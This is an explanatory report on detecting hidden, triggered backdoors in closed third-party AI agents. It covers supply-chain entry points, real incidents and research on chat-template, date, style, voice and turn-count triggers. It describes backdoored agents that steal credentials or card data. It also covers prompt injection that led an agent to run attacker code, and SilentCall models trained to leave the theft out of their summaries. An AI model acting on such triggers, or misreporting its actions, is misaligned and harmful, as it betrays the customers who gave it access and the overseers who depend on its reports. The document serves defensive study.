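# Detecting hidden, triggered behaviour in third-party AI agents whose code is closed

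## A closed AI agent, its vendor and its access

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it take actions, such as querying a database or sending an email. Many organisations buy their agents from another company, the vendor, and connect them to their own systems. To act on those systems, an agent needs credentials, which are the keys and tokens that the systems accept as permission. The agent is usually closed, meaning that the customer can examine neither the vendor's code nor the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves.

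An intruder or a dishonest employee could tamper with the agent at the vendor's end. The agent might then answer questions and close tickets properly for months, until a condition chosen by the attacker is met, and then use its access to copy or destroy the customer's data. The attacker does not have to guess a password or get through a firewall, because the customer has already given the agent access. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cyber-security agencies class a compromised agent as an insider threat that can take data out or disable defences "while appearing to function normally".

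### The parts of an agent

An invented but ordinary example is a support agent that a vendor runs on its own servers. It reads and updates the customer's database of account holders (the people who write in for help) and sends them email. It makes 20,000 tool calls a day. A tool call is a request from the model for the surrounding software to carry out an action.

An account holder emails to say that her parcel went to an old address. A language model only takes in and puts out text, so it needs the software around it, called the harness, to act on her email. The harness assembles a prompt from the vendor's standing instructions, the email, a list of available tools and any notes it has stored from earlier conversations (the agent's memory). The model outputs a tool call to look up the account. The harness picks the call out of the text, attaches the credential, sends the query to the customer's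 database and adds the result to the next prompt. The model then produces a second call to change the address and a third to send a reply. At three calls a ticket, 20,000 calls a day is between six and seven thousand tickets.

Product names tend to blur the line between the harness and the model. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's coding product, in which Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model. According to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), developers now train leading models with specific harnesses in the loop, so the harness is part of how the agent behaves. A customer's tests of a model in one harness therefore do not fully cover how it behaves in another.

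The location of the credential matters most for security. The harness holds the credential and attaches it to queries, so the model never needs to see it. Someone who controls the harness can therefore send the database a query that the model never produced. Someone who controls only the model can still do a great deal, depending on how much the harness checks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a harness that may confine actions to a sandbox but does not check the model's output. *What makes a harness a harness* favours ordinary code that compares the agent's claims with the real state of the system. Customers generally do not know which kind of harness a closed agent uses.

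### Three forms of supply

Agents reach customers in roughly three forms, and the form decides how much the customer can see.

A hosted agent runs on the vendor's servers, often with a model that belongs to a third company. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Of these, 23 were fully closed, while the vendors of the other seven had published their harness or framework. The frontier labs and the Chinese developers run their own models, but most other vendors relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. HubSpot's Breeze, one of the hosted products, leaves the buyer little to control or inspect. The customer fills in fields in a prompt template, the platform selects an OpenAI model automatically, and, according to the Index, "the deployer cannot inspect underlying model behavior".

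The harness in an installed package runs on the customer's machines. The model usually runs on its provider's servers, and the harness calls it over the network. The customer can often read the harness code, unless the vendor has compiled or scrambled it.

In the last form, the customer downloads the model's weights, runs the model itself, and writes or chooses the harness. The customer can open every file, but the weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can read a hidden instruction in them the way they could in code. The US standards institute NIST (2025) considers ordinary vulnerability scanning useful for some supply-chain risks in AI, but says that finding deliberate tampering inside a model requires new methods.

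| What the customer can see | Hosted by the vendor | Installed as a package | Built on downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | What it sends, but not the full prompt | What it sends, and often the full prompt | Everything |
| Replies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool calls on its own systems | Yes, in its own logs | Yes | Yes |
| Network traffic | Only what passes between vendor and customer | All that leaves its machines, though encryption may hide the contents | All |
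| Harness code | No | Often | Yes |
| Weights | No | Usually not | Yes, as numbers |
| What stays hidden | Standing instructions, memory, model version, the vendor's suppliers | The remote model and any change to it | The training data and training process |

Some vendors also let customers watch the agent work. Ten of the 30 agents in the index gave detailed traces of their actions and reasoning, and six gave summaries. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user hit a limit. These counts rest on public documents, so a vendor may well show more to a large customer under contract. But even then, the vendor's harness writes the trace, so anyone who has tampered with the harness may be able to edit the trace too. The customer's database and mail servers write their own logs. For a hosted agent, those logs are the only record of its actions that a compromise at the vendor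 does not automatically affect.

### Tokens and scopes

Before a database query is answered, authentication establishes who sent it and authorisation determines what the sender may do.

The crude way to let an outside program in is to give it a password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard that most of the web now uses instead, describes several problems with this. The outside company has to store the password, and it gets far more access than it needs. The owner cannot cut off one company without changing the password for all of them. If any of those companies is broken into, the intruder gets the password and everything it protects.

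OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a string of characters that stands for a limited permission. Hardt's standard has four roles, which fit the support agent like this. The customer is the resource owner. Its database is the resource server. The vendor's harness is the client, the program that wants access. The customer's login service acts as the authorisation server, which issues the tokens. An administrator signs in to the login service and approves the vendor's request, the login service issues a token to the harness, and the harness presents that token with every query. (Where no person is there to approve, the harness can authenticate as itself under an arrangement made beforehand.)

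Each token has a scope, the list of actions it permits. The support agent's tokens might cover reading accounts, updating accounts and sending mail, but not deleting accounts. If the harness tried to delete an account, the database would reject the request with an insufficient-scope error.

Each token also has a lifetime. In a sample response in the companion standard *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the access token lasts 3,600 seconds, or one hour. It comes with a refresh token, which the client sends only to the authorisation server to obtain new access tokens of the same or narrower scope. The administrator therefore does not have to approve the agent every hour, but an intruder who can use the refresh token can also keep obtaining access tokens until the customer revokes the refresh token.

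The tokens in that companion standard are bearer tokens, which anyone who holds one can use without proving that they also hold a secret key. A successor standard, *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, was still a draft at its last revision in September 2026 (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026).

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that 45.6% of organisations still run their agents on shared API keys, secret strings that several programs use at once. It also points out that any credential, however well designed, can verify what an agent is without guaranteeing what the agent will do. If a request to change an address arrives with a valid token, the database changes the address, whether or not the account holder asked for it.

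### Backdoors, triggers and payloads

In a supply-chain compromise, an attacker reaches a target through something the target gets from a supplier. In 2020, for example, intruders slipped malicious code into updates of SolarWinds' network-management software. The kind that concerns an agent's buyer is a vendor-level compromise, in which an attacker tampers with the agent, or with the secrets it holds, at the vendor or one of the vendor's suppliers. The attacker can steal the agent's access tokens without altering the agent, or can alter it to leave a backdoor.

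A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen condition, the trigger, is met. The harmful action that follows is the payload. Long before language models, programmers called this kind of code a logic bomb. David Tinley, a contractor who wrote software for Siemens, pleaded guilty in 2019 to planting several. The trigger was a certain amount of time passing, and the payload was a malfunction that Siemens then paid Tinley to repair. The scheme lasted about two years and was discovered only because Tinley was out of town during one of the failures and had to hand over the password to the software.

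The trigger of a logic bomb is a line of code, which anyone with the code and enough patience can find. An agent's harness can contain such a line. A trigger in the model is harder to read, because an attacker creates it by training the model on examples that pair a certain input pattern with a certain behaviour, and the association ends up spread through the weights. NIST's glossary covers only triggers in the model, and adds that they must be rare in normal use for the attack to succeed, because otherwise people will notice. In the support agent, a pattern that appeared by chance in one call in a thousand would set off the payload 20 times a day, and somebody would probably complain within the week. At one call in ten million, it would do so about once in 500 days.

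*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) covers both cases with a wider category, dormant payloads, which may be in the weights or in another supply-chain component. The trigger may come after thousands of sessions, or may never come during evaluation.

Vendors of workflow agents also use "trigger" for the event that starts a task, such as a new email or a change in a database. From here on, the word means only the hidden condition.

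### Prompt injection

Agents can also do harm when nobody has tampered with them. For example, an email to the support desk might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, to send the last hundred account records to an outside address, and the agent may comply. This attack, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, as NIST explains. The email's text sits in the prompt alongside the vendor's instructions, and nothing firmly separates the two.

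NIST classifies attackers by what they control. In an indirect prompt injection, such as the white-lettered email, the attacker controls material that the model will read while it works. An attacker needs control of the model's weights to poison it directly. Chu similarly distinguishes an external attacker, who has no access to the system and can only place content where the agent will find it, from a supply-chain attacker, who can alter the model, the tools or the framework.

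An injected instruction has to arrive in the agent's input, so the customer can often find it afterwards in its own mailbox. With a backdoor, the instruction is already inside the agent, and the trigger can be a date or an ordinary-looking phrase that would mean nothing to a reader. A filter that searches incoming mail for suspicious commands may stop the email with white lettering, but it won't catch a message that triggers a backdoor by mentioning a certain street name, because that message contains no suspicious command.

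A hidden trigger and a prompt injection can look alike from outside. An outsider who knows the trigger phrase can put it in an email, and the database log will then show the same burst of lookups as after an injection. An investigator has to check whether anything in the input called for the action. If nothing did, tampering is a serious possibility, though an ordinary model error could also explain it.

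### The customer's question

In the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. On a strict reading, the support agent should not access account records at all. Yet eight of the 13 business-workflow agents that Staufer and colleagues documented connect to customer-relationship software and update its records, so vendors are selling agents for this kind of work.

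The guidance includes a scenario about a support agent. An organisation adds a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and an attacker compromises that component. Because the agent relies on old, cached permissions, the attacker gets into account-management functions, and from there into the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Much of the damage comes from the organisation's own mistakes. A more careful customer would grant narrow scopes, check permissions on every request and keep the support agent away from billing. The agent would still need to read accounts and send email to do its job, and those two permissions are enough for it to email the contents of the database to an outsider.

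A human reviewer also couldn't keep up with the agent's tool calls. At 20,000 calls a day, the agent makes one every 4.3 seconds on average, and a reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each would need about 167 hours to check one day's calls. A payload that copied 50 accounts, one lookup at a time, would make up 0.25% of the day's calls, and each lookup would resemble the thousands of legitimate ones around it.

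A good record does not show that an agent is safe either, because a backdoored agent can have the same record as a clean one until its trigger comes up. Both can close the same tickets, use valid tokens and satisfy account holders. The security team that has to approve the connection already knows that the agent works, but still has to determine what evidence would show that it will not act against the customer.

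## Where a compromise can enter, and the cases on record

The team can begin by listing the places where somebody could have tampered with the agent. One way is to take a single tool call from the database log, such as the one that changed the account holder's address, and work backwards through everything that helped produce it.

The database accepted the call because it came with a token, which the vendor stores alongside its other customers' tokens. The harness sent the call, so a compromise could enter through its code, the software libraries behind that code, or the build system that turns it all into a release. The model generated the call from a prompt that included tool descriptions and notes from memory. A small program called the chat template had joined the parts of that prompt into one text. The model's behaviour depends on the data someone trained it on, and perhaps on an adapter,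 a small file of extra weights that specialises a model for a job.

For each item, the team asks who can change it. The vendor of a hosted agent may refuse to answer or give an answer that nobody can check, but asking can still reveal that the vendor doesn't know where its model file came from. The table gives the likely answers for the support agent, and the table's last column describes the period before the payload runs.

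| Entry point | Who could tamper with it | Does the change survive a restart? | Does it survive a new model? | What the customer would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and weights | The model's developer, anyone who can plant text in the training data, anyone who can swap the file | Yes | No, unless the new model shares the poisoned data or weights | Nothing |
| Adapter | The vendor, or a contractor who trains it | Yes | Usually not, as an adapter fits one base model | Nothing |
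| Chat template and other files packed with the weights | Anyone who repackages and republishes the model | Yes | Only if the vendor keeps the old template | Nothing |
| Harness code and updates | The vendor's developers, and the authors of every library they use | Yes | Yes | Nothing, unless the customer installs the package itself |
| Tools and skills | Their authors, and whoever controls the listing | Yes | Yes | The text or code, but only of tools it installed itself |
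| Stored memory | The vendor, and anyone whose text the agent reads and keeps | Yes | Yes | Rarely anything |
| The vendor's build system | An intruder or employee with access to it | Yes | Yes | An official release |
| The vendor's store of customer tokens | An intruder or employee with access to it | The agent is unchanged; stolen tokens work until they expire or the customer revokes them | As for a restart | Nothing until the thief uses a token, then valid requests in its own logs |

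Vendors change models often, but a new model removes a compromise only if the tampering was in the old model. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) gives a separate remedy for each location. Poisoned weights need replacing, and files such as the template need reinstalling with them. Memory needs rebuilding from records of known origin. A malicious skill or plugin requires rebuilding the software environment and changing every credential it could reach. The customer can't tell from its own log which remedy applies, because tampering in several of these places can produce the same tool calls.

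Some entry points are open to complete outsiders. Matsuoka reviews an experiment in which 250 documents, or 0.00016% of the largest training run, were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The payload was only gibberish, so the result doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a model to steal records. Memory may be easier to reach than training data. In AgentPoison, another experiment in the review, researchers poisoned less than 0.1% of the records that the agents consulted, without changing the model, and the attack worked more than 80% of the time on average. Startup files can also hold a payload. Researchers sent one message to OpenClaw, an open-source agent, which copied the payload into its own startup configuration. The payload was still there after five restarts in all 90 persistence trials.

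An attacker can steal an agent's stored access tokens without tampering with the agent, as happened to customers of Salesloft's Drift chat agent in 2025. No test of the agent would detect the theft, because nothing is wrong with the agent itself.

### Backdoors in chat templates

A compromise can enter through the chat template, which few people would suspect. The template inserts the markers that show a model where the standing instructions end and the user's message begins, and it runs on every input to the model. In GGUF, a popular file format for downloadable models, the template is stored in the same file as the weights. Model developers typically publish only the full-size weights, and volunteers make most of the smaller GGUF files that people run. By April 2026, Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, held more than 1.8 million of these files.

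Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, added fewer than ten lines to chat templates and left the model weights unchanged. The added lines search the latest user message for a trigger phrase. If they find it, the template puts the attacker's instruction at the start of the prompt, above the vendor's own. Otherwise, the template's output is identical to the original's. The model is working normally when it follows the attacker's instruction, because the instruction sits where a legitimate operator's would. In the support agent, an account holder's email might well arrive as the user message, so an everyday phrase in an email could trigger the attack.

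The experiment had four conditions: a clean or a poisoned template, each with and without the trigger phrase. This design shows whether the phrase alone, or the poisoned template alone, changes the model's behaviour. In one test the phrase was "please answer precisely", and the payload was an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. Fogel and colleagues asked each of 18 models from seven families 500 factual questions per condition. Mean accuracy fell from about 90% to 15% when the poisoned template was combined with the phrase, and changed by less than two percentage points on average in the other conditions. The errors were easy to miss. For example, one model answered that Tesla's father had wanted him to be a doctor, when the right answer was a priest.

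A second payload was an instruction to include the attacker's web address in replies. The models complied 90% of the time when the address was to be visible, 81% when it was to be hidden in the page's code and 67% when it was to be encoded. They never included the address unless the backdoor and the phrase were both present.

The results for agents were more uneven. Fogel and colleagues ran three fairly small models through 3,868 episodes on two benchmarks. On AgentDojo, which simulates office, banking and travel tasks, the triggered agent carried out the attacker's task in 69% of runs with GPT-OSS-20B, 61% with Mistral-8B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. On Agent Security Bench, Mistral-8B reached 83%. GPT-OSS-20B reached 34%, but it also picked the attacker's tool in 17% of clean runs, so the backdoor only doubled an already high rate. In most of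 the runs where Qwen3-8B failed to carry out the attacker's task, its reasoning dealt only with the user's task or reached the length limit, so its low score is not a sign of caution. Even a 19% success rate would be enough for an attacker targeting an agent as busy as the support agent.

Filters against prompt injection helped little. The defence built into AgentDojo made no measurable difference because it marks off suspicious content in emails and web pages, and this payload doesn't arrive through either. One defence on the other benchmark cut Mistral-8B's rate to 36%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any legitimate task.

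Fogel and colleagues also poisoned the template of a shopping agent. The template searched for the words "Card Number" and "CVV", which appear on ordinary checkout pages, so nobody had to send the agent a trigger. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent the buyer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual. In three trials that never reached a checkout, it sent nothing. Seven trials is a small sample.

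When the team uploaded poisoned models to Hugging Face, the site's security scanners did not flag them. The scanners look for malware and unsafe code, and the template contained neither. Anyone who has the file can compare its template line by line with the one the model's developer published, but this will also raise false alarms because companies often customise templates for good reasons. If the agent is hosted, only the vendor can make this comparison, and the customer can ask whether the vendor does so.

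### Clean versions followed by malicious ones

Researchers built the template backdoors, while the attacks on record came through packages, editor extensions and skills. Most of those attacks had no trigger in the sense used here.

An attacker can publish harmless versions of a product and then a harmful one, which is delayed malice. With a true trigger, a single version behaves well until its condition is met. If a test clears a harmless version 15, the result is correct, and the customer errs only by assuming that it also holds for version 16. If the tested version contains a hidden trigger, clearing it is itself a mistake. Customers who install packages themselves can hold back each update until somebody has checked it. Customers of a hosted agent often don't know when the vendor changes anything, so delayed malice and a true trigger can look identical from the outside.

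The package postmark-mcp was a simple case of delayed malice. It let agents send email through the mail service Postmark using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. An impostor copied Postmark's own code and released it on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. Koi, the security company that discovered the email theft, counted 15 versions that worked properly. Version 1.0.16 then added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address on the impostor's domain. Postmark was not involved and had not published its MCP server on npm.

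ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the impostor's upload of the package to 15 September 2025 and the release of the malicious version to 17 September. If so, the 15 clean versions came out within about two days, which is hard to reconcile with Koi's account of trust built up over months. Koi's figure of 300 affected organisations is a guess, which assumes that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. A single test email through version 1.0.16 would have exposed the theft to anyone who looked at the mail log. The agent could not have noticed, because it called the tool to send an email and received a success message.

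The campaign on skills.sh was harder to catch. A skill is a set of written instructions that an agent loads for a certain kind of task, so an attacker can tamper with one in plain English. According to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, an impostor cloned the popular AI tool Paperclip and its skills. The cloned skills were still harmless when they began to collect installs on the skills.sh marketplace on 5 July 2026. On 11 July the impostor added a setup guide with instructions for agents to download and run a program from the impostor's server. The program searched more than 100 locations for passwords, keys and cloud credentials and sent back what it found.

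By 2 August the marketplace's counters showed more than 1.7 million installs across the family of skills. Nobody knows how many victims there were, because the counters record installs rather than people and many of the skills refer to one another. Most of the installs probably came after the switch. The skills had been clean for only six days, and on the day of the switch the marketplace's trending list showed 46,600 installs across six of them.

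The same attacker also put two malicious packages on PyPI, the Python software registry. Researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, but the skills stayed up for three weeks. Their main files described legitimate tasks, and the harmful command was in the setup guide, which an agent would open only if it had to install or start Paperclip.

That makes skills.sh a mixed case. The skills changed on 11 July, which is delayed malice, but their behaviour after that date also depended on a condition. A tester whose machine was already running Paperclip might have seen nothing wrong. Still, the condition was an ordinary event rather than a secret signal, and anyone who opened the guide could read the command. The program came from the attacker's server each time, so the attacker could have replaced it without editing the skills again.

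More packages may become malicious in a later update. According to TechRepublic's *77 Counterfeit Open VSX Extensions Collected Developer and CI/CD Data*, Pluto Security found in July 2026 that unrelated accounts had taken 150 names on Open VSX, a marketplace for editor extensions. A developer who switched editors could install one of these extensions by mistake. None was actively malicious at the time, but many already contained changes that made them run whenever the editor started.

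### Malicious releases under the real name

A careful buyer might have noticed that postmark-mcp did not come from Postmark, but checking the publisher's name would not have helped in the cases that follow.

On 17 February 2026, somebody used a stolen publishing token to release version 2.3.0 of the command-line program for Cline, a coding agent. The release remained available for about eight hours. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account, traces the theft to another AI agent, Claude, which Cline had set up to sort incoming bug reports and allowed to run commands. Anybody could file a report, and instructions in its title could trick Claude into running an attacker's code. That code could then plant files in a cache that Cline's nightly release process also used, and so reach the publishing tokens.

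Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January. Cline did not act until Khan made it public on 9 February. The company then removed the faulty set-up within 30 minutes and started replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong npm token. The exposed token kept working for another eight days, although the management page showed no active tokens.

The payload in the Cline release could have been worse. The release contained one added script, which installed OpenClaw, a legitimate program, as soon as the user installed Cline. The script had no trigger and turned out not to be malicious. The main program was byte-for-byte identical to the previous version's, so a customer that compared only the main programs would have found no difference.

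LiteLLM is a library that many developers use to connect their software to models from different companies, so it tends to run on systems that hold valuable keys. Its chief executive and chief technology officer report in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) that the malicious version 1.82.7 was released at 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026, and 1.82.8 soon after. PyPI quarantined both after about 40 minutes. Schaumann (2026), in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, describes code to steal credentials and install a backdoor, and says that the attackers apparently got in through an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner. An agent's customer could thus be exposed by a compromise at a company that supplies one of the vendor's own suppliers. A vendor can compare its copies of LiteLLM with the checksums in LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), which cover the releases that LiteLLM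 has audited, but the vendor's customers would have to trust its account of the result.

On 29 October 2026 a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension appeared in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor. It was available for about 11 hours and affected at most 5,000 users, according to Cursor's notice in Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026). The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. It added the attacker's key to the machine's list of keys allowed to log in, tried about once a minute to connect to the attacker's server, and sent back the names, but not the values, of up to 40 settings that looked like credentials. The attacker's login failed on many machines because the extension lacked the administrator rights to turn on remote access.

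Microsoft said the attackers did not get in through Anthropic's own systems, according to Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026). The tampering happened somewhere between the vendor and the customer, so an audit of the vendor would have missed it. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security told Help Net Security that "checking the publisher name doesn't help when the publisher is real".

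In both the LiteLLM and Cursor attacks, the malicious code came in a later version, but the earlier clean versions were the real vendor's honest work, not bait. Reports on both use "backdoor" to mean lasting access for an intruder, not triggered behaviour. Once the Cursor extension had provided that access, the attacker could have chosen when to use it, so the code needed no trigger.

Matsuoka recounts that in July 2025 an attacker used an access token with overly broad permissions to insert an instruction into an official release of Amazon's Q Developer extension. The instruction directed the agent to delete local files and cloud resources. A syntax error stopped it from running, and Amazon withdrew the release. Without that error, the damage would have depended on what each user's agent had permission to delete.

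### Triggers inside a single version

The best-documented true trigger in a vendor's update is still the one in the 2020 SolarWinds attack, which did not involve AI. The intruders got into the company's build system and swapped in a malicious source file while the software was compiling. SolarWinds then signed the result as its own, so the signature confirmed where the update came from but not what was in it. Around 18,000 customers installed the update.

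The malicious code did nothing for 12 to 14 days. It then checked the machine and its network, and stayed inactive if the machine did not belong to an organisation's network, if the network's name suggested a test system or SolarWinds itself, or if certain analysis tools were running. A customer that tested the update in a laboratory for a week would have found nothing. A three-week test might also have found nothing, because a laboratory tends to have the features that kept the code inactive. The security company FireEye discovered the attack in December 2020, about nine months after the first of these updates went out, and only after the intruders had broken into FireEye's own systems.

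Shai-Hulud 2.0, a worm that spread through 796 npm packages in November 2025, also had a true trigger. It stole credentials and copied itself into further packages. Matsuoka notes that if it could do neither, it destroyed the files in the user's home directory. On a test machine with working credentials and an open network connection, the destructive code might never have run.

Both triggers were in ordinary code. Matsuoka found no public case in which investigators had confirmed a backdoor trained into the weights of a released model.

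### The sequence that nobody has documented

Matsuoka grades the evidence for each part of an attack separately. Level A is a controlled experiment, such as BadAgent, in which researchers trained agents to take harmful actions on a trigger and succeeded more than 85% of the time. Level B is a weakness in a real product, with no proof that anyone meant harm or that the problem is widespread. Level C is a confirmed malicious product or a real break-in, such as the Amazon Q release or the 157 malicious skills that another team confirmed among 98,380 public ones. Level D is conjecture. The levels describe kinds of evidence and don't rank its strength. A Level A experiment may be very convincing evidence that an attack is possible, but it doesn't show that anyone has carried one out.

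The grades for the separate parts of the attack cannot be combined into a grade for the whole. The full attack requires someone to plant a hidden rule in agents at many organisations, and the rule has to last until a signal activates it. The agents must then have the authority to destroy something important, and the victims must fail to contain the damage or recover in time. Matsuoka found evidence for each part but, in sources up to 5 August 2026, no public case of the whole sequence. The Cursor extension came later, but it is not an example of the full attack because it acted immediately and destroyed nothing.

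It is debatable how reassuring this finding is. An implant that has worked perfectly so far would not appear in anyone's records, and Matsuoka offers the finding as "neither dismissal nor prediction". The sequence also requires destruction across many organisations at once, whereas a single customer should be concerned about much smaller attacks. The support agent's customer could lose its account records through just one altered agent, one trigger and the token it has already issued.

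## How a trigger hides malicious behaviour

Researchers have trained small models to behave well until a trigger appears. Their experiments show what can serve as a trigger and how an agent with a backdoor can pass a trial and a set of benchmarks.

### One agent, two rules

For a model with fixed weights, Matsuoka writes a backdoor as a conditional policy, a rule for choosing actions that has two branches:

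```
p(a | x, e, m, h) = p_benign(a | x, e, m, h)      if T(x, e, m, h) = 0
p(a | x, e, m, h) = p_malicious(a | x, e, m, h)   if T(x, e, m, h) = 1
```

The trigger predicate T is the attacker's yes-or-no question about the situation, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The probability that the agent takes action *a* depends on what it is reading (*x*), its surroundings (*e*), its memory (*m*) and its harness (*h*). The agent follows the benign rule when T = 0 and the malicious rule when T = 1.

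For the ticket about the lost parcel, *x* is the account holder's email. The surroundings include the record the database returns and the tool descriptions. The memory is the agent's notes from earlier tickets, and the harness supplies the vendor's standing instructions and any permissions it enforces. Suppose the attacker's trigger requires that the email mention Larch Street and that the prompt give a date after 1 March. Almost every ticket fails this test, so the agent looks up the account, changes the address and replies. When a Larch Street email arrives in April, the agent's most likely next action is to look up somebody else's account, using the same tools and token as it does for other tickets.

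The customer observes only the branch that the agent follows in the current situation. If T stayed at 0 throughout two weeks of testing, the team would get a very good estimate of the benign rule from more than 90,000 tickets but learn nothing about the malicious one. The formula applies whether the attacker has put the malicious rule in the weights or in another part of the agent.

Trained models only approximate the formula, so researchers measure how often the payload runs when the trigger is present (the firing rate) and when the trigger is absent (the false-firing rate). An attacker wants a firing rate near 100%, a false-firing rate near zero, and an agent that is otherwise as useful as a clean one.

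### What a trigger can depend on

The examples in this table are invented. The trial is an ordinary one: a month of real tickets, with nobody looking for a backdoor.

| What the trigger depends on | Example for the support agent | Would the trial meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| A phrase | The email mentions a particular street | Only by chance, or if the attacker sent it |
| A topic | "Refund" and "passport" appear in the same email | Probably, if the topic is part of the agent's normal work |
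| A writing style | The email reads like a legal contract | Yes for a common style, no for a rare one |
| A date | The prompt gives the year as 2028 | No, if the date falls after the trial |
| A person's identity | One account holder gets in touch | Only if that person did so during the trial |
| The tools available | The agent can update accounts | Yes with the real tools, no in a chat demonstration |
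| State built up over several turns | The conversation reaches its ninth reply | Rarely, if most tickets close sooner |

A trigger phrase lets the attacker choose when the malicious behaviour starts, and it can be placed outside the messages sent to the agent. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) put the phrase in a comment in a program file that a coding agent would read as part of its work. The payload was a command to upload the kind of file that holds a project's passwords and keys. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used a word in the model's previous reply as the trigger, which a filter on incoming messages would not check.

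Topic triggers can consist of words that the intended victims use every day. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, chose pairs such as "memory" and "care" to target people looking after relatives with Alzheimer's disease. When the trigger appeared, the agent looked up what it had stored about the user and hid the details in what looked like a web search. The three models, with 7 to 20 billion weights, did this on more than 94% of questions containing the trigger. When the trigger consisted of two or more words, they did it on at most 0.3% of 5,000 general questions.

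That low false-firing rate would not hold among carers, who use those words all the time. A trial with real carers would probably set off the trigger on its first day. The team might still miss the theft, because the agent also answers the question, and only someone checking its outgoing requests would notice the problem.

A writing style can act as a trigger in a similar way, but the attacker can supply it. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who sends a company's assistant an email or support ticket in the chosen style. In the experiment, the backdoor made the assistant add a sentence with a web address to its reply; harmful tool calls were not tested. When the researchers trained the backdoor into the models, biblical wording triggered it at least 97% of the time, and text without that style triggered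 it up to 2.5% of the time. At 2.5%, the support agent would add the address to about 170 ordinary replies a day, which would lead to complaints.

The best evidence that a person's identity can be a trigger comes from speech recognition. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd et al., 2026) trained speech-recognition models to misbehave when they heard one particular person, in most tests the actor Judi Dench. Two minutes of real recordings, supplemented with synthetic speech, were enough. One model, Whisper-medium, misbehaved on 90% of new recordings of Dench and 1.7% of recordings of other people. In another test, the speech model inserted a request for a $5,000 transfer into the target's transcripts. Agents running on GPT-4o and Claude models then received these transcripts and made the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases.

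Nobody has to send anything to set off such a backdoor, and the transcript contains the added request but no trace of the trigger. A trial would miss the backdoor unless the target happened to call during it. However, the tampering visibly raised Whisper-medium's error rate on one set of clean recordings, from 6.7% to 13.2%. The experiment tested only voices, so it is not direct evidence about triggers based on a customer's account.

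A trigger can depend on how a conversation has progressed, even when no single message is unusual. The models in Lu, He and colleagues (2026), *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, behaved normally for eight replies and switched to the malicious behaviour from the ninth onwards. On average, the trigger worked on 98.1% of the later replies, and the models behaved normally on 99.96% of the earlier ones, though the main payload was only a fixed reply. A tester who opens many short conversations would never reach the ninth reply, and longer conversations take longer to run and read. *Chain-of-Trigger* (2025) describes a stricter condition for agents, in which several triggers must appear in a set order over successive steps. If one is missing, the agent abandons the malicious sequence and can look unusually robust.

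### SilentCall: a year as the trigger

A language model has no clock, so it can use the current date only if the prompt contains it, as harnesses commonly ensure. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor triggered by the date in the prompt, built into two open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family with 4 and 8 billion weights.

The models worked as agents that carried out software tasks by running commands. They did only the assigned work if the prompt gave a year before 2026, but if it gave 2026, they also issued a command to upload the machine's stored credentials to an outside address. The researchers tested 1,000 conversations with the trigger and 1,000 without, changing only the year, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the date.

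All six poisoned versions, three of each size, fired on at least 99.6% of triggered requests. Their false-firing rates ranged from zero to 0.6%. In 95% to 97% of the triggered cases where the payload ran, the agent issued the malicious command together with the one the user needed, so the user's task still went ahead.

None of the agents' replies mentioned the upload when the researchers used greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely next word or word fragment. With random sampling, at most 0.4% of replies mentioned it. When the researchers gave the original model a history containing the same upload, more than 90% of its replies mentioned it. The poisoned models had learned this omission from example replies that left the upload out. An agent's summary of its own work is therefore poor evidence of what it did. The support agent's team would have to compare the summary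 with the database and mail logs.

Pallakonda and colleagues also ran 18 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding, tool use and safety on the poisoned models, the originals and clean comparison models trained in the same way but without the poisoned examples. The original model with 8 billion weights averaged 55.5, the clean comparison 56.0 and the poisoned versions between 55.4 and 56.1. With 4 billion weights, the poisoned versions scored about six points below the original, and the clean comparison scored seven below. A buyer might have noticed that drop, but the extra training caused it, not the poison.

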